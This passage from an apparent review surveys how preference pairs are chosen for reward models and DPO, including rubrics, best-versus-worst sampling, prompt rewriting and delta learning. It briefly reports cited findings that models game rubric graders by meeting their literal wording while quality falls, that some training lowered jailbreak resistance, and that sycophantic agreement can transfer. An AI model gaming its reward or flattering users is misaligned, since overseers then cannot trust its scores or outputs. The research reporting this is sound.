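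Such failures were rare in a public dataset with 32 responses per prompt. Gui, Shao and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was correct at least as often as the average response. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. On those problems, picking the highest-scoring of 32 responses was less accurate than picking one at random, by 7.6 percentage points with Nemotron-340B and 17.1 points with InternLM2-7B. Using half the data to choose a limit on $n$ raised accuracy on the other half by 9.2 points across the six exceptions and by 0.9 points across all 65 combinations.

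Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a limit would help almost as well as tail calibration did, scoring 0.97 against 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That difference is well within the uncertainty. A reward model that does poorly at the top usually does poorly elsewhere too, so a developer can learn a good deal from average accuracy. But this evidence covers only best-of-32, and reinforcement learning can push much further into the tail. The tasks also score answers only as right or wrong, so a developer can use them to check whether a reward model ranks wrong answers above right ones, but not whether it ranks two good answers in the correct order.

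### Rubrics refined on strong responses

A developer can use responses from stronger models to get comparisons among the best responses, but a reward model may then learn those models' style instead of what makes their answers good. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1-mini checked each response against the criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the response met.

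GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric from the prompt alone, then read two responses and revised the rubric to tell them apart. In a medical example, two answers identified a dangerous blood clot behind the eye and tied at 18 points out of 20. The revised rubric included a criterion for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Only one answer mentioned this, and it scored 25 points to the other's 22.

The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the "diverse" version, GPT-4.1 repeatedly compared the two top-scoring responses from a pool written by 16 leading models. The model being trained was Qwen3-8B-Base, and GPT-4.1 judged its answers against those of Qwen3-8B, a version that had already been trained further. The last two columns show how often the rubric matched GPT-4.1's judgments on pairs of responses from the stronger and the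 weaker Qwen model, with ties counted as errors.

| Training method | General win rate | Health win rate | Finance win rate | Accuracy, stronger pairs | Accuracy, weaker pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% | – | – |
| Initial rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
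| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The total gain from refinement is well beyond noise, but the added gain from using a great pair instead of a good one is less certain. On 1,000 general test prompts, that difference was 3.3 points, only about one and a half standard errors, though health and finance showed similar gains. On a fourth set of prompts, from LMArena, it was just 0.3 points. In longer health and finance runs, win rates under the initial and single-pair rubrics peaked early, then dropped quickly, while the diverse rubrics delayed the decline until late in training.

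Great pairs raised accuracy mostly on the stronger responses, as the theory suggests. But the experiment doesn't show that comparing two great responses caused this gain. Good and great pairs came from different models, and GPT-4.1 could have copied facts from Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers into the rubric without comparing them. Pairing a great response with a poor one might have worked as well, but nobody tested that or the use of four good pairs. Fine-tuning directly on two Gemini 2.5 Pro responses per prompt came within a point of the single great pair on general and health prompts, though it did much worse on finance.

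GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the results. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both so that disagreement between two judges wouldn't add noise to the comparison. The win rates therefore measure how well a rubric captures GPT-4.1's own preferences. HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by experts, gives a partial check. Scores there rose from 0.300 with the initial rubric to 0.351 with the diverse one, but fell to 0.291 with one good pair.

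Later work checks rubric training against other judges. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites evidence that models learn to satisfy a rubric's literal wording while their overall quality drops. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training grader's verdicts with the unanimous verdicts of three leading models from different families. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regrades responses every 20 training steps with a stronger judge from another family. A constant bias in a judge would raise or lower all its scores by the same amount, so it couldn't make quality appear to fall while the training score rises.

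Zhang and colleagues also trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on health prompts, with GPT-4.1 labelling 5,000 pairs from each source. Pairs of the base model's own, mostly weak responses led to a win rate of 26.8%, while pairs of Gemini 2.5 Pro responses led to 22.4%. For this kind of reward model, using responses from the language model being trained seems to have mattered more than using better responses. Using both sets raised the win rate to 30.7%, but the HealthBench score was 0.303, the same as with the weak pairs alone. The extra wins may therefore be due more to a style that GPT-4.1 rates highly than to better medical answers.

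## Experiments that vary which samples are paired

When each pair consists of the best and worst responses in a pool, sampling more candidates makes the chosen response better and the rejected one worse. Xiao and colleagues found that increasing the pool beyond about 20 samples stopped producing better models. They then trained 84 models to find out which pairs work best.

### Larger pools, worse results

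The experiments used UltraFeedback prompts and four starting models: Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each in a base version fine-tuned on demonstrations and in its maker's chat version. The reward model ArmoRM scored the responses. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the Llama chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after DPO on best-versus-worst pairs. Its win rate before DPO was 23.8%. The middle column gives the average score gap between the two responses if the scores follow a bell curve.

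| Samples per prompt | Expected gap in standard deviations | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 31.9% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 4.6 | 43.0% |
| 200 | 5.5 | 43.1% |
| 400 | 5.9 | 42.0% |

Increasing the number of samples from two to five added 13 points, and increasing it from 20 to 400 subtracted five points. Results for the base Llama model fluctuated with no clear gain, results for the base Mistral model declined, and results for the Mistral chat model improved slightly before declining.

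Xiao and colleagues tested whether the chosen or the rejected response was causing the problem. They took 200 samples per prompt and marked seven positions in each prompt's scores: the lowest score, the highest score, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations (SD) above and below the mean. With the higher-scoring response as the chosen one, these positions allow 21 pairings, which makes 84 training runs across four starting models.

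For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best pairing had a chosen response 2 SD above the mean and a rejected response 2 SD below it. Its win rate was 48.18%, about 3 points higher than with best-versus-worst pairs from five samples and 5 points higher than with best-versus-worst pairs from the same 200 samples. This pairing also did best in most comparisons with the other models. When the two responses were 2 SD and 1 SD above the mean, the win rate was 34.63%. None of the 84 models did worse than its starting point.

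A smaller repeat with 400 samples per prompt shows how the result depends on each end of the pair.

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: 2 SD above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 SD below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 SD below the mean | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| At the mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 SD above the mean | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 SD above the mean | 28.4% | – |

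The worst results came from pairs of two good responses. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) similarly warns that a strong rejected response weakens the training signal even when the chosen one is excellent. But the small gap seems to matter more here than the high quality. Training on near-top pairs about 1 SD apart gave win rates of 28.4% and 35.2%. Training on the better and worse of two random samples, which are also about 1 SD apart on average, gave a similar 31.9%.

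### How precise the optimum is

Xiao and colleagues call a rejected response at 2 SD below the mean crucial for the best performance, but their practical recipe suggests that the exact position matters much less. A developer with few samples can't estimate a prompt's mean and standard deviation well, so they use the worst of five random samples as the rejected response and the best of all $n$ samples as the chosen one. They describe the worst of five as an effective proxy for the 2 SD point.

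If scores follow a bell curve, the worst of five responses is on average only about 1.16 SD below the mean. It falls more than 2 SD below the mean 11% of the time and above the mean 3% of the time, so the other 86% of rejected responses lie between those two points. The rejected response would average 2 SD below the mean if it were the worst of about 27, and about 2.75 SD below if it were the worst of 200.

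The recipe still works. All four models improved as $n$ rose from 5 to 200, although Llama-3-8B-Instruct slipped slightly between 100 and 200. The likely reason the recipe works is in the 400-sample table. When the chosen response is the highest-scoring one, moving the rejected response from the mean to 2 SD below it changes the result by less than a point. The worst of five responses nearly always falls within that range.

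The conventional rule of pairing the best sample with the worst also comes close to the supposed optimum if the pool is the right size. The best and worst of 20 samples lie on average 1.87 SD above and below the mean, almost the same positions as in the winning pair. Training on them gave 46.9% on AlpacaEval 2, against 48.2% for the winning pair, a difference well within the benchmark's noise. Even the winning pair's 3-point advantage over the best and worst of five samples is only about one standard error if the two evaluations are treated as independent, and the highest of 21 noisy results is likely to be partly due to chance.

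The drop in win rate from rejecting the lowest-scoring responses looks more solid. Xiao and colleagues also tried rejecting the responses closest to 3 SD and 4 SD below the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, each of these will usually be the lowest-scoring response in a pool of 200, so these two runs nearly repeated the best-versus-worst run. The three win rates were 43.1%, 43.6% and 44.1%, compared with 48.1% for rejection at 2 SD. Near-repeats at the top of the scale differed by even less.

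The last step down covers only 0.75 SD on a bell curve, yet it hurts training substantially. Moving the rejected response up by 2 SD, to the mean, does almost no harm. One possible explanation is that the lowest scores belong to rare failures, such as broken or off-topic text, which lie much further down than a bell curve would put them. The model hardly ever writes such responses, so learning to avoid them changes its usual output very little. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) supports this with an extreme case from experiments on code, where rejecting gibberish added little to training on the chosen responses alone at three of four model sizes.

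Reward-model errors are another possible explanation, since picking the lowest of 200 scores tends to select responses that ArmoRM underrates. If errors were equally large at both ends, picking the highest score should also do harm, by selecting overrated responses. But with the rejected response fixed at 2 SD below the mean, choosing the highest-scoring response gave 48.1%, about the same as the 48.2% from choosing the one at 2 SD above the mean. Errors of equal size at both ends therefore can't explain the result, though errors could still be more common at the bottom.

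### Low loss without better answers

Xiao and colleagues recorded the training loss for six of the pairings, all with the highest-scoring response as the chosen one. The best-versus-worst pairs had the lowest loss. When the rejected response was 2 SD above the mean, the loss stopped falling early, a sign that the model couldn't tell the two responses apart. Lower loss generally went with better results, except for the best-versus-worst pairs.

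A low DPO loss requires large implicit margins, so training on the best-versus-worst pairs increased the margins, but this didn't produce better answers. This is direct evidence against judging a preference dataset by how much it lowers the training loss.

This is much weaker evidence that large margins do harm. The six losses come from six different datasets, and an easy dataset will have a low loss whether or not training on it damages the model. The rejected responses changed along with the margins, so either could be responsible. A better test would be to train on best-versus-worst pairs but stop when the average implicit margin matches that of the 2 SD pairs. If the win rate recovered, the large margins would be the cause.

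Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, which usually means memorising the training data. That seems unlikely here because each model saw each pair only once. The loss at each step was measured on pairs the model hadn't trained on yet, so a low loss means the model had learned a distinction that carried over to new best-versus-worst pairs. That distinction may have been of little use for writing better answers.

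They also offer a mathematical argument. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of $n$ scores grows roughly as $2\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations. If this gap goes into the logistic function, the function saturates and the learning signal shrinks. But the gap is a predicted margin, and the DPO loss contains only the implicit margin, which starts at zero for every pair. The argument must also assume that implicit margins grow faster on pairs with wider score gaps, which the loss curves suggest but the score formula alone doesn't imply.

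*Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes how the loss can fall without the answers improving. The implicit margin can grow while the probabilities of both responses fall, if the rejected response's falls faster. The lost probability then goes to unrated responses outside the data. Tracking the two probabilities separately would show whether this happened with the best-versus-worst pairs.

### One reward model and one main test

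The 84-model study defines every position by ArmoRM's scores, so "2 SD below the mean" reflects ArmoRM as much as quality. Xiao and colleagues repeated the worst-of-five recipe with a Skywork reward model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the win rate again rose with the number of samples and then levelled off. This supports the recipe, but it doesn't test whether the best position for the rejected response is the same under another reward model, because the experiment varied only the chosen response.

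The other weakness is the reliance on AlpacaEval 2. Arena-Hard, a set of 500 more demanding prompts that also uses a model as judge, showed a smaller difference in the same direction. With 400 samples, rejecting a response 2 SD below the mean gave a win rate of 37.3%, compared with 34.5% for rejecting the lowest-scoring response. Xiao and colleagues also quote a result of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2 from Meng and colleagues, who trained the same starting model with DPO on best-versus-worst pairs from five samples. Xiao and colleagues' own version of that recipe reached 45.2%. This 3-point gap between two teams using the same recipe is as large as the gain from the best pairing.

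Larger pools brought no benefit on tests with fixed answers. With the worst-of-five recipe, accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, was 61.4% with either five or 200 samples. Between the same pool sizes, accuracy went from 76.9% to 77.3% on the maths problems of GSM8K, and from 40.6% to 39.7% on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. All these scores were above the starting model's, so DPO helped at both pool sizes. Better pair selection may mostly have taught the model to write the kind of answer that a judge prefers.

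### Moderate gaps and high ratings

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, used a broader set of tests. They trained Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama, and collected responses from it and 16 other open models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rated each response individually from 0 to 9. Each dataset had the same number of pairs. The six test suites covered chat, instruction-following, coding, maths and reasoning.

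Pairs with a rating gap of 2 or 3 worked best, beating pairs with a gap of 1 by an average of 1.29 points and pairs with a gap of 4 or more by an average of 5.42. On Arena-Hard, they led pairs with a gap of 1 by 0.2 points and pairs with a gap of 4 or more by 11.8. In a second experiment, He and colleagues kept the distribution of gaps the same and varied the chosen response's rating. Pairs with a chosen response rated at least 8 beat those with one rated 6 or lower by an average of 9.35 points. Both patterns held when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did the rating.

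A developer who follows both rules rejects responses rated 5, 6 or 7. Fifteen of the 17 models had average ratings between 6.1 and 7.2, so the typical rejected response in such a pair is of ordinary quality. This fits the plateau that Xiao and colleagues found between the mean and 2 SD below it, although the reward model, rating scale and sources of the responses were different.

The harm from wide gaps may have a different cause in *AIR*, however. One of the 17 models, Phi-3-mini, averaged only 3.59. It probably wrote a large share of the rejected responses in the widest pairs, and a model trained on those pairs could learn to avoid Phi-3-mini's habits instead of poor answers in general. He et al. have evidence of such shortcuts. When every chosen response came from Tulu 3 and every rejected one from another model, the average over three tests fell from 29.4 to 23.4. With the roles reversed,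 it fell to 15.9, below the 16.9 that Tulu 3 scores with no preference training. This can't have happened in the 84-model study, because each model wrote both responses itself.

He and colleagues added their rules one at a time to a 14,000-pair dataset, and all the changes together raised the average by 5.31 points. The moderate gap added the least, 0.45 points, and requiring a highly rated chosen response added another 1.36. Asking the rater to score one response at a time instead of two together added 1.78 points, about four times as much as the moderate gap. The size of each gain may depend on the order in which the changes were made.

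### Changing one side at a time

Raising the chosen response's rating while keeping the gap fixed also raises the rejected response's rating, so *AIR* can't show which one matters more. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of each response separately. For each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, they took five responses, mostly from models other than Tulu 3, and used a Skywork reward model to sort them into five tiers. They then trained Tulu 3 and averaged each result over three random seeds.

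The quality of the chosen response affected the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 more than the quality of the rejected one. When the worst response was always rejected, improving the chosen response from the second-lowest tier to the best raised the win rate by about 11 points, from 25.8% to 26.7%, 30.9% and then 36.5%. When the best response was always chosen, rejecting successively better responses instead of the worst lowered the win rate by about 3 points, from 36.5% to 34.5%, 34.2% and then 33.6%.

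This is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' results, even though the worst available response made the best rejected one. Their recipe also rejects the worst response in a pool of five, because that response isn't extreme in the way the worst of 200 is.

In another comparison, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses the same but used worse rejected ones. Widening the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 in a second dataset added 0.8. They conclude that wide gaps help mainly because pairs with wide gaps tend to have better chosen responses.

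That conclusion may hold only when the model couldn't easily have written the chosen responses itself. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best responses, without any rejected ones, reached 35.8%, nearly as good as DPO, so much of the benefit came from imitating better answers. When both responses come from the model in training, it has less to learn from imitating the chosen one, and the contrast with the rejected one probably matters more. In the 84-model study, changing only the rejected response moved the win rate by up to 20 points.

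### Rewriting the prompt

A developer can also rewrite the prompt to improve the whole pool of responses before picking a pair. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, observe that vague prompts get poor responses. One of their example prompts asks, without context, how long the needle inside the monkey's ear is, and the model invents an answer. The rewritten prompt asks for the typical length of needles used in veterinary procedures on monkeys' ears.

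Their method samples two responses from the model being trained and scores them with ArmoRM. If the lower score is below a threshold, GPT-4o rates the prompt on seven criteria, including clarity, completeness and answerability, and rewrites it. The model then answers the new prompt, and the cycle repeats up to three times. The last two responses become the preference pair. Each rewrite costs about a quarter of a cent.

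With 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and a base version of Llama-3-8B, rewriting raised the length-controlled win rate after DPO from 11.90% to 18.78%. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 12.95% to 14.60%. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, so these figures aren't comparable with those of Xiao and colleagues.

Lee and colleagues credit clearer prompts with producing better chosen responses and fewer trivially bad rejected ones. On their account, a better rejected response keeps a pair useful for longer, because a pair with a trivially bad one soon loses its weight in training.

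The scores suggest that this second mechanism has only a small effect. In a preliminary study, Lee and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 1,500 prompts. For the clearest prompts, the best response averaged 0.150 and the worst 0.092. For the poorest prompts, the averages were 0.128 and 0.063. The gap between best and worst was 0.058 for clear prompts and 0.065 for poor ones, so it narrowed by 0.007, or about a tenth. The responses themselves improved by much more, 0.022 for the best and 0.029 for the worst. By this measure, pairs for clear prompts are only slightly harder, but both of their responses are better. The results of Pan and colleagues suggest that the improvement in the chosen response matters more than the improvement in the rejected one.

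Discarding prompts by their reward scores lowered the win rate from 11.90% to 9.00%. This also counts against the second mechanism, because discarding them should have helped if trivially bad responses were the main problem. However, the smaller dataset may have hidden a benefit.

Rewriting also changed what some prompts asked for. People who compared 60 prompts before and after rewriting judged that 22% had shifted slightly and 8% a lot. The model may have improved simply because it trained on clearer requests. When GPT-4o rewrote every prompt once without the ratings on the seven criteria, the win rate was 16.23%, compared with 19.54% with them. General rewriting by a strong model thus accounts for more than half of the gain.

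One could isolate the effect of the rejected response by keeping the rewritten prompts and their chosen responses, sampling more answers, and pairing each chosen response with an answer that scores as low as the original rejected response. If the win rate stayed high, better rejected responses wouldn't be the cause.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. Lee and colleagues ran several versions of the DPO experiment on Llama-3-8B, using other reward models from the OpenAssistant project or a fine-tuned Llama model in place of GPT-4o.

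| Who rewrote the prompts | Who scored the responses | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ArmoRM | 11.90% | 18.78% |
| GPT-4o | ArmoRM to select prompts, OpenAssistant to label pairs | 11.71% | 13.86% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAssistant | 16.56% | 17.20% |
| Fine-tuned Llama model | ArmoRM | 17.59% | 19.00% |

The first and last rows should have nearly the same baseline, since both use original prompts, the same kind of starting model and ArmoRM's labels. But their baselines differ by 5.7 points, almost as much as the headline gain of 6.9. Where the baseline was high, rewriting added only 0.6 or 1.4 points. Still, the length-controlled win rate rose in all ten comparisons of this kind, including those with Mistral and SimPO, so rewriting probably helps. When the model generated new pairs over several rounds of training, the gain after the third round was below one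 point with each of three labelling methods.

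## Experiments with pairs in which both responses are weak

When a model writes mostly bad responses, a developer may have no good ones to choose. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the model can still improve by learning to prefer a weak response to a weaker one. They call the quality gap between the two the "delta". According to the hypothesis, preference training on such a pair can raise the model above the chosen response's level, even when that response is no better than what the model already writes and imitating it would not help.

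In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained models to prefer the less wrong of two wrong answers. The models' answers then became less wrong, and were sometimes right.

### Learning from responses worse than the model's own

Geng and colleagues removed every response in UltraFeedback from models rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then trained the stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. The 8B model averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before this training. Training it to imitate the chosen responses lowered the average to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

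Most of that 8.4-point difference comes from the damage done by imitation. DPO's gain was 0.6 points, and more than half of it came from one benchmark, IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit.

A second experiment used a quality that anyone can count, the number of bold headings in a response.

| Training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Bold headings per response |
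|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Imitating responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

No response in the 3-over-2 pairs had more than three headings, yet the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading. It learned from the pairs to add headings, but not when to stop. This is strong evidence that DPO can push a model's behavior beyond anything in its training data. DPO could amplify any other consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses in the same way, whether or not the developer wanted it.

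In a third test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, so no training response was better than it could already write. Its average score on the eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of them. Training with the labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2. These effects are small, but reversing the labels turned the gain into a loss, as the hypothesis predicts.

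### Matching Tulu 3 with two small models

The large test used the recipe behind Tulu 3. The Tulu 3 team had collected responses from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, to 271,000 prompts and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but generated every chosen response with Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without using a judge. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks.

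| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tulu 3 after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tulu 3 data | various | 63.0 |

Qwen 3B and the starting model had similar average scores but different strengths. On the MATH benchmark, for instance, Qwen 3B scored 63.1 and the starting model 31.2. More than two thirds of the total gain came from MATH, AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA, and Qwen 3B was ahead on all three before training. Part of the gain may therefore be ordinary learning from a better teacher. That can't explain all of it, because the trained model scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, twice Qwen 3B's own score, and also improved on IFEval, where Qwen 3B was weaker than the starting model. Training on Qwen 1.5B responses chosen over Qwen 0.5B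 responses is a stricter test, because Qwen 1.5B scored 11 points below the starting model. The gain in that case was smaller, at 2.1 points.

The result doesn't seem to depend on one starting model or on the crude rule that the bigger model's response is better. OLMo 2 7B also did about as well when trained on pairs that preferred Qwen 3B's responses to Qwen 1.5B's (55.0) as it did on the original preference data (54.8). When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen pairs, it agreed with the rule 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels gave a score of 62.9.

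The same training made Tulu 3 easier to jailbreak, or talk past its refusals. Its average score on three tests of resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suggest that training moved Tulu 3 in the wrong direction on this trait because Qwen 3B is itself easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B. But Llama 3B is harder to jailbreak than Llama 1B, and training on that pair also lowered resistance, to 82.0. The original Tulu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, so the prompts that all these datasets share may be part of the cause. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) raises a related concern about models learning to agree with users.

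### How wide the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues varied the gap by building a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of Qwen 2.5 models, which come in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a five-point scale. The gap for a dataset is the difference between its two models' average scores.

Performance rose as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tulu 3 data fell on the same curve, which helps explain the tie in the large test, since both datasets had gaps above that threshold. The exact threshold deserves little weight because it comes from one starting model, one family of generators and one judge.

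Better chosen responses also improved results as the model writing them approached the starting model's level, but helped only slightly more after that. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model even beat imitating the 72B model's responses.

Training on the 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B datasets made Tulu 3 worse. In both runs, the chosen and rejected responses both became less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both responses are far better than the model's own, making the rejected one less probable suppresses good behaviour. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because 32B over 14B also paired two strong models and did not lower the score below its starting point.

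### Why two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, where a model uses $d$ weights to sort inputs into two classes. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and the perfect weights, $\theta^*$. The cosines of this angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher are $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$, respectively.

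The student learns to prefer the better teacher's answer to the worse teacher's. Where the teachers agree, the two answers cancel and the student learns nothing. Where they disagree, it moves towards the better teacher. Averaged over many inputs, it moves along the difference between the teachers' weights (each scaled to length 1),

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

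Both teachers may point mostly in wrong directions, but the better one points a little more towards $\theta^*$, so the difference always has a component in the right direction. The student improves if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle > 0,$$

where $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's scaled weights and of $v$ that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The first term is the useful signal. It grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. The second term measures how far the update reinforces mistakes that the student already makes. With many weights, unrelated mistakes are nearly perpendicular, so this term is usually small. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs satisfy the condition once there are more than 2,000 weights.

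The proof is more informative about the direction of the change than about its size. In that example, if all three models' mistakes are exactly perpendicular, the student's accuracy can reach at most about 80.2%. Training past that point lowers it, eventually towards 57%, because $v$ contains both teachers' mistakes as well as the signal.

Results should be much better if the teachers make the same mistakes. If their errors point in exactly the same direction, the subtraction removes most of the error, and $v$ alone would classify 85% of inputs correctly, better than either teacher. A student whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs could reach about 87%. This may be a reason to pair two models from one family, though language models are very different from logistic regression.

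### The case for better chosen responses

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan and colleagues started from the same Tulu 3 checkpoint and concluded that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen response. They ran experiments that changed one side of the pair at a time, and also compared datasets with nearly equal average quality gaps between chosen and rejected responses. Better chosen responses added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the gap was wide and 7.1 when it was narrow.

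They also work out what DPO would converge to, using the same log-ratio reward that Pukdee and colleagues derive. With chosen responses drawn from $\pi_w$ and rejected ones from $\pi_l$, the optimum is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the starting model, this reduces to $\pi_w$, so the trained model reproduces the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve.

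At the values of $\beta$ that developers use, the formula fits delta learning at least as well. With $\beta=0.1$, it raises the ratio of $\pi_w$ to $\pi_l$ to the tenth power, so a response twice as likely under $\pi_w$ as under $\pi_l$ has its probability multiplied by 1,024 before rescaling. This can take the model far past the chosen responses. Another of their theorems states that DPO leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if the data don't contain it. The theorem assumes that training on one response doesn't affect others, but in a real network all responses share the same parameters. The model that wrote 81 headings was trained on preference data that contained no response with that many.

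A third theorem helps show when the chosen response must be good. If the current model writes the rejected responses itself and $\beta$ is small, DPO is almost the same as imitating the chosen ones. In experiments, this form of DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, close to the 35.8% from plain imitation. In the geometric picture, the update subtracts the student from the teacher, so it points the right way only if the teacher is better than the student. Delta learning instead subtracts a model weaker than the teacher, so the update can point the right way even when the teacher is worse than the student.

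That can't settle the main disagreement, because in the main experiments of both papers other models wrote most or all of the rejected responses. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of test. Pan and colleagues rely mainly on AlpacaEval 2, which is one of the 11 benchmarks that the other paper averages. Using the best chosen responses instead of those from the second-lowest tier added 11 points on AlpacaEval 2, which would add just one point to an 11-benchmark average. The same change added 1.1 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on IFEval.

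The starting quality of the chosen responses may explain more. Geng and colleagues found that this quality matters until it reaches the level of the model being trained. UltraFeedback contains many responses from 2023 models, so its lower tiers may well fall short of that level, and both papers' findings suggest that better chosen responses would help there. Weak pairs from these tiers were still useful, since training a model to prefer the second-lowest tier to the lowest raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7% to 25.8%. With prompts from Open Assistant 2, the same kind of pair raised the score only to 15.2% and lowered the IFEval score from 74.3% to 66.5%.

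One experiment could reconcile the two papers. Researchers would score the starting model's own responses on the same scale as the data, then use chosen responses that score below, at and above that level, vary the rejected responses separately, and report the full set of benchmarks. If both papers are right, improving the chosen responses should help a lot when they are below the model's level and much less when they are above it, except perhaps on AlpacaEval 2.

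### Olmo 3 and the risk of learning a model's style

*Olmo 3* uses delta learning to build its preference data, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. For the reasoning version, it reports that training a 7B model to imitate the 32B model's responses lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. But the 32B model scored 83.2 on the same tests, so this isn't a case of two weak responses improving a stronger model.

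For the version that answers without a long chain of reasoning, the team compared several kinds of preference data.

| Preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Older OLMo 2 data | 55.5 |
| Newer, stronger generators with a GPT judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 |
| The same, always rejecting the worst response | 57.4 |
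| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| The last two combined | 60.4 |

Better generators alone did not improve on the older data, probably because nearly all the responses were good and the pairs had little contrast. More data didn't always help either, as results on AlpacaEval 2 and a set of logic puzzles levelled off or got worse beyond about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. The team treated dataset size as a setting to tune. Olmo 3.1 kept the DPO stage, and its reasoning model differs from Olmo 3's in that it had longer reinforcement learning afterwards.

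A fixed pair of models invites the shortcut that He and colleagues found, because each generator's habits are a clue to the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how strong such a clue can be. If the two models use some feature, such as bullet points, in shares $p_c$ and $p_r$ of their responses, a rule that looks at nothing else picks the chosen response with accuracy

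$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If a formatting feature appears in 80% of one model's responses and 30% of the other's, a classifier that sees only that feature can identify which model wrote a response with 75% accuracy. Collecting more pairs doesn't reduce that accuracy. For one pair of models, a simple classifier that saw only formatting could perfectly separate their responses to GSM8K problems.

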